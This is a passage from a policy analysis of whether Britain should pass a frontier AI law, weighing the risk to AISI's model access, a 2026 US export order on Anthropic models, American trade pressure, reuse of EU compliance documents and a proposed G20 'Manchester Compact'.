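A developer could also release a model in Britain a few months late, and it would take much less provocation to do that than to withhold the model for good. GovAI found that companies already do this occasionally. Even a short delay could matter a great deal to a hospital defending its computers against an attacker who already had the newer model, though it would hardly matter to an accountant. Reynolds made a similar point when he warned that Britain could lose the technology it needs to deal with AI's risks. This risk is a good reason to give defenders early access under any approval scheme and to be careful about long waits.

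### AISI's early access

Officials' fear that developers will stop showing AISI unreleased models is more plausible, because developers could do so without losing any customers. A law could make access a condition of selling in Britain, but it would be much harder to require access before an American launch. A developer that resented the law could launch in the United States in March, show AISI the model in April and start selling it in Britain in May. This would be legal, but AISI would learn about any danger later than it does now.

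But developers also benefit from AISI's work. According to Constantin, AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. Developers would rather learn about such capabilities from a friendly tester than from a criminal, and a new law would not change that.

Parliament could also write the power so that it applies only when cooperation fails. A developer that gave AISI satisfactory access under a voluntary agreement would have no further duty, while one that refused could receive a legal demand. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator, as Ritchie and colleagues proposed, would also help preserve cooperation. As under the present arrangement, neither measure would guarantee that AISI saw a model before Americans could buy it.

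### The American order of June 2026

Britain can also lose access to models without passing any law. This happened in June, when the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had just released. Officials had reportedly found ways to get round the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

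The department used an export control directive, a legal order that restricts who may receive a technology, to make Anthropic suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic said the government had given it no specific details of the security concern, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026) reported. Both models were offline by 13 June, four days after their release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

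Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that Anthropic disabled the models worldwide, including for Americans, and called the order disproportionate. The company probably went this far because the order applied by nationality rather than location. It covered a British student in Boston but not an American banker in London. An online service can block users by location, but it does not normally know their nationality. Anthropic could hardly have separated the two groups without checking passports, so an order about foreigners affected everyone. This resembles the mechanism Bradford describes for EU rules.

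AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, so the British government had access within seven weeks of the order, if it had lost access at all. Anthropic released newer versions of both models in November. But the US government could still use its export powers on a later model.

The June order weakens Reynolds's argument but doesn't refute it. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, and that did not protect its access. But a decision about legislation depends on how much a law would add to the existing risk to access, and the order doesn't show that it would add nothing. Reynolds could answer that a country this dependent on American decisions should avoid giving Washington another grievance.

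British organisations could reduce the risk in other ways. A bank that relies on one American model could arrange to switch quickly to another supplier, or keep an open-weight model ready on its own computers. Switching to another American supplier would not help if an order covered all of them, but an open-weight model would keep working. Both precautions make sense whether or not Parliament passes a law.

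### American trade pressure

The US government could also retaliate, even if its companies were willing to comply. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations that targeted American technology companies. Among the taxes he told them to examine was Britain's digital services tax, a 2% levy on the British revenue of large online companies. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

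Such threats have worked at least once. Canada dropped its own digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. But American pressure does not always succeed. Britain kept its tax in the trade deal it reached with the United States that May.

Tariffs could cost Britain far more than the loss of one model would cost a developer. British companies exported about £59 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If trade stayed the same, an extra tariff of five percentage points would come to about £3 billion a year, ten times the profit at stake in the table, though American importers would pay part of it and trade would probably fall. A developer's threat to withhold a model is less credible when its British profit is large, but that profit does not limit what Washington might do. The risk of retaliation is therefore a better argument against a demanding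 law than the one Reynolds emphasised.

The risk depends on what the law requires. The United States would find it harder to call a reporting duty discriminatory if California and New York imposed a similar duty on the same companies. This would be only a partial defence, because the Trump administration wants to override those state laws too.

Britain and the United States also have a technology agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025. The two governments said they intended to work together on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing, to develop "pro-innovation" AI policies, and to strengthen cooperation between AISI and its American counterpart. The deal is a memorandum of understanding, so it creates no legal obligations. It does not stop Parliament from regulating American developers, and it gives neither AISI nor British customers a right of access to any model.

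The deal can still give Washington some leverage. In December 2025 the US government suspended work on it over wider trade complaints, reportedly including Britain's digital services tax and food standards. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time. The suspension suggests that the United States will use technology cooperation to press for concessions in other areas, and that Britain cannot guarantee that cooperation by leaving AI unregulated.

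### Accepting EU documents as proof

Britain could make its own rules cheaper for developers to follow by accepting evidence they have already prepared for the EU. It does this for other products. Since 2024, its medicines regulator has had a faster route for drugs that trusted foreign regulators have approved, and companies can still sell many goods in Britain with the EU's CE safety mark.

A British law on frontier AI might require a safety framework, a report on each model and prompt notice of serious incidents. A developer could meet the first two requirements by sending the British government the documents it had already given the EU's AI Office, so e in the formula above would be close to 100%. Britain would not need the EU's permission, because the documents would be the developer's own. A developer that stayed out of the EU would have to write the documents for Britain.

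Britain could accept EU documents as evidence without treating them as conclusive. EU law does not presume that a company complies with the Act because it follows the Code of Practice, so it would be odd for Britain to do so. A sensible law would let the regulator ask further questions, such as whether the tests covered a danger to the National Health Service. It would also have to provide for the possibility that the EU weakens its requirements. Britain could keep its own minimum list and accept EU documents only as long as they covered everything on it.

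A negotiated arrangement could give developers an extra reason to grant AISI access. If the AI Office agreed to count AISI's tests towards the outside evaluation that the Code requires, one set of tests would serve both markets. This would take longer to arrange, and the Commission might want something in return.

### Legislating only for testing and incident reports

A narrower law, corresponding to the light duty in the table, would require only access for official testers and reports of serious incidents, leaving out safety frameworks. Britain could copy the EU's reporting deadlines, so a developer could send the same notice to both authorities on the same day.

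The six developers that reached an agreement with President Trump in September have already promised independent audits. If Britain required them to share the results, they would have little extra work to do, though their lawyers might hesitate to send details of weaknesses abroad. The June order also suggests that the US government could object on security grounds. The law would need strict confidentiality rules, and might have to let a developer show its most sensitive findings to AISI in person instead of sending a copy.

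Under such a law, British officials would know more but still could not stop a release. Parliament could give them that power, with a high threshold for using it. Developers might worry about that power more than the tests, since it is the part of the law most likely to cost them sales and the one they would least like other countries to copy.

Reynolds opposes even mandatory testing, but his argument about lost access is weakest when applied to a notice requirement. A leading developer would be unlikely to give up the British market to avoid sending a notice it had already written.

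### Acting with a group of countries

Several countries acting together have more bargaining power than one. If ten countries of Britain's size adopted the same duty, a developer that stayed out would lose £3 billion in the example instead of £300 million, and one that complied could prepare most of the evidence once for all ten. A developer would also gain less by staying out of any one of them to deter others.

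A possible group already exists. In September 2026 Norway and Finland launched an initiative to secure international control over AI, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. So far the initiative is a joint appeal with no agreed legal duties.

The extra bargaining power would also be smaller than one might expect from the number of countries, because the AI Act already applies in Germany, Finland and Ireland. A developer that sells there has to comply whatever else those governments sign. Britain, Canada and Norway would add their own markets to the EU's, and could do so most quickly by accepting the same evidence as the EU rather than spending two years drafting new requirements.

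### The Manchester Compact

The government prefers a much larger group. Burnham wants the G20, which includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit in November 2027. It would build on four guardrails covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami this month and offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

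Only this option addresses Reynolds's point about the race. If the American and Chinese governments both required developers to prove that people could control a new system, neither country's companies would fall behind the other's by doing the tests. A British law could not achieve that, even with the EU's help.

Agreement in the G20 will be difficult, however, because it works by consensus, so one government can block or water down a text. Its declarations are also not legally binding. In September a White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Later that month Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for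 governments*).

A compact may still be possible despite the American objection to new bodies, because countries could agree on common tests and have existing institutes, such as AISI and its American counterpart, carry them out. But a text that both the United States and China would sign might add little to the 2024 Seoul commitments, which left companies to decide which risks were intolerable.

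Byrne asked Burnham whether the developers would accept the four principles. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham answered that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed and that even they were becoming worried. This is encouraging, but a chief executive who wants governments to intervene may still oppose a duty that delays the company's next model.

The compact also doesn't require Britain to wait. Ministers could introduce a short bill on testing and incident reports in 2027, accept EU documents as evidence, and include a power to replace its requirements with the compact's standards if the G20 agrees on any. Other governments might take British proposals more seriously if Britain had already tried them at home. Washington could treat the bill as a provocation during the negotiations, which is the best diplomatic reason to hold it back. But if ministers began drafting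 only after a failed summit in November 2027, the law might well not take effect until 2029.
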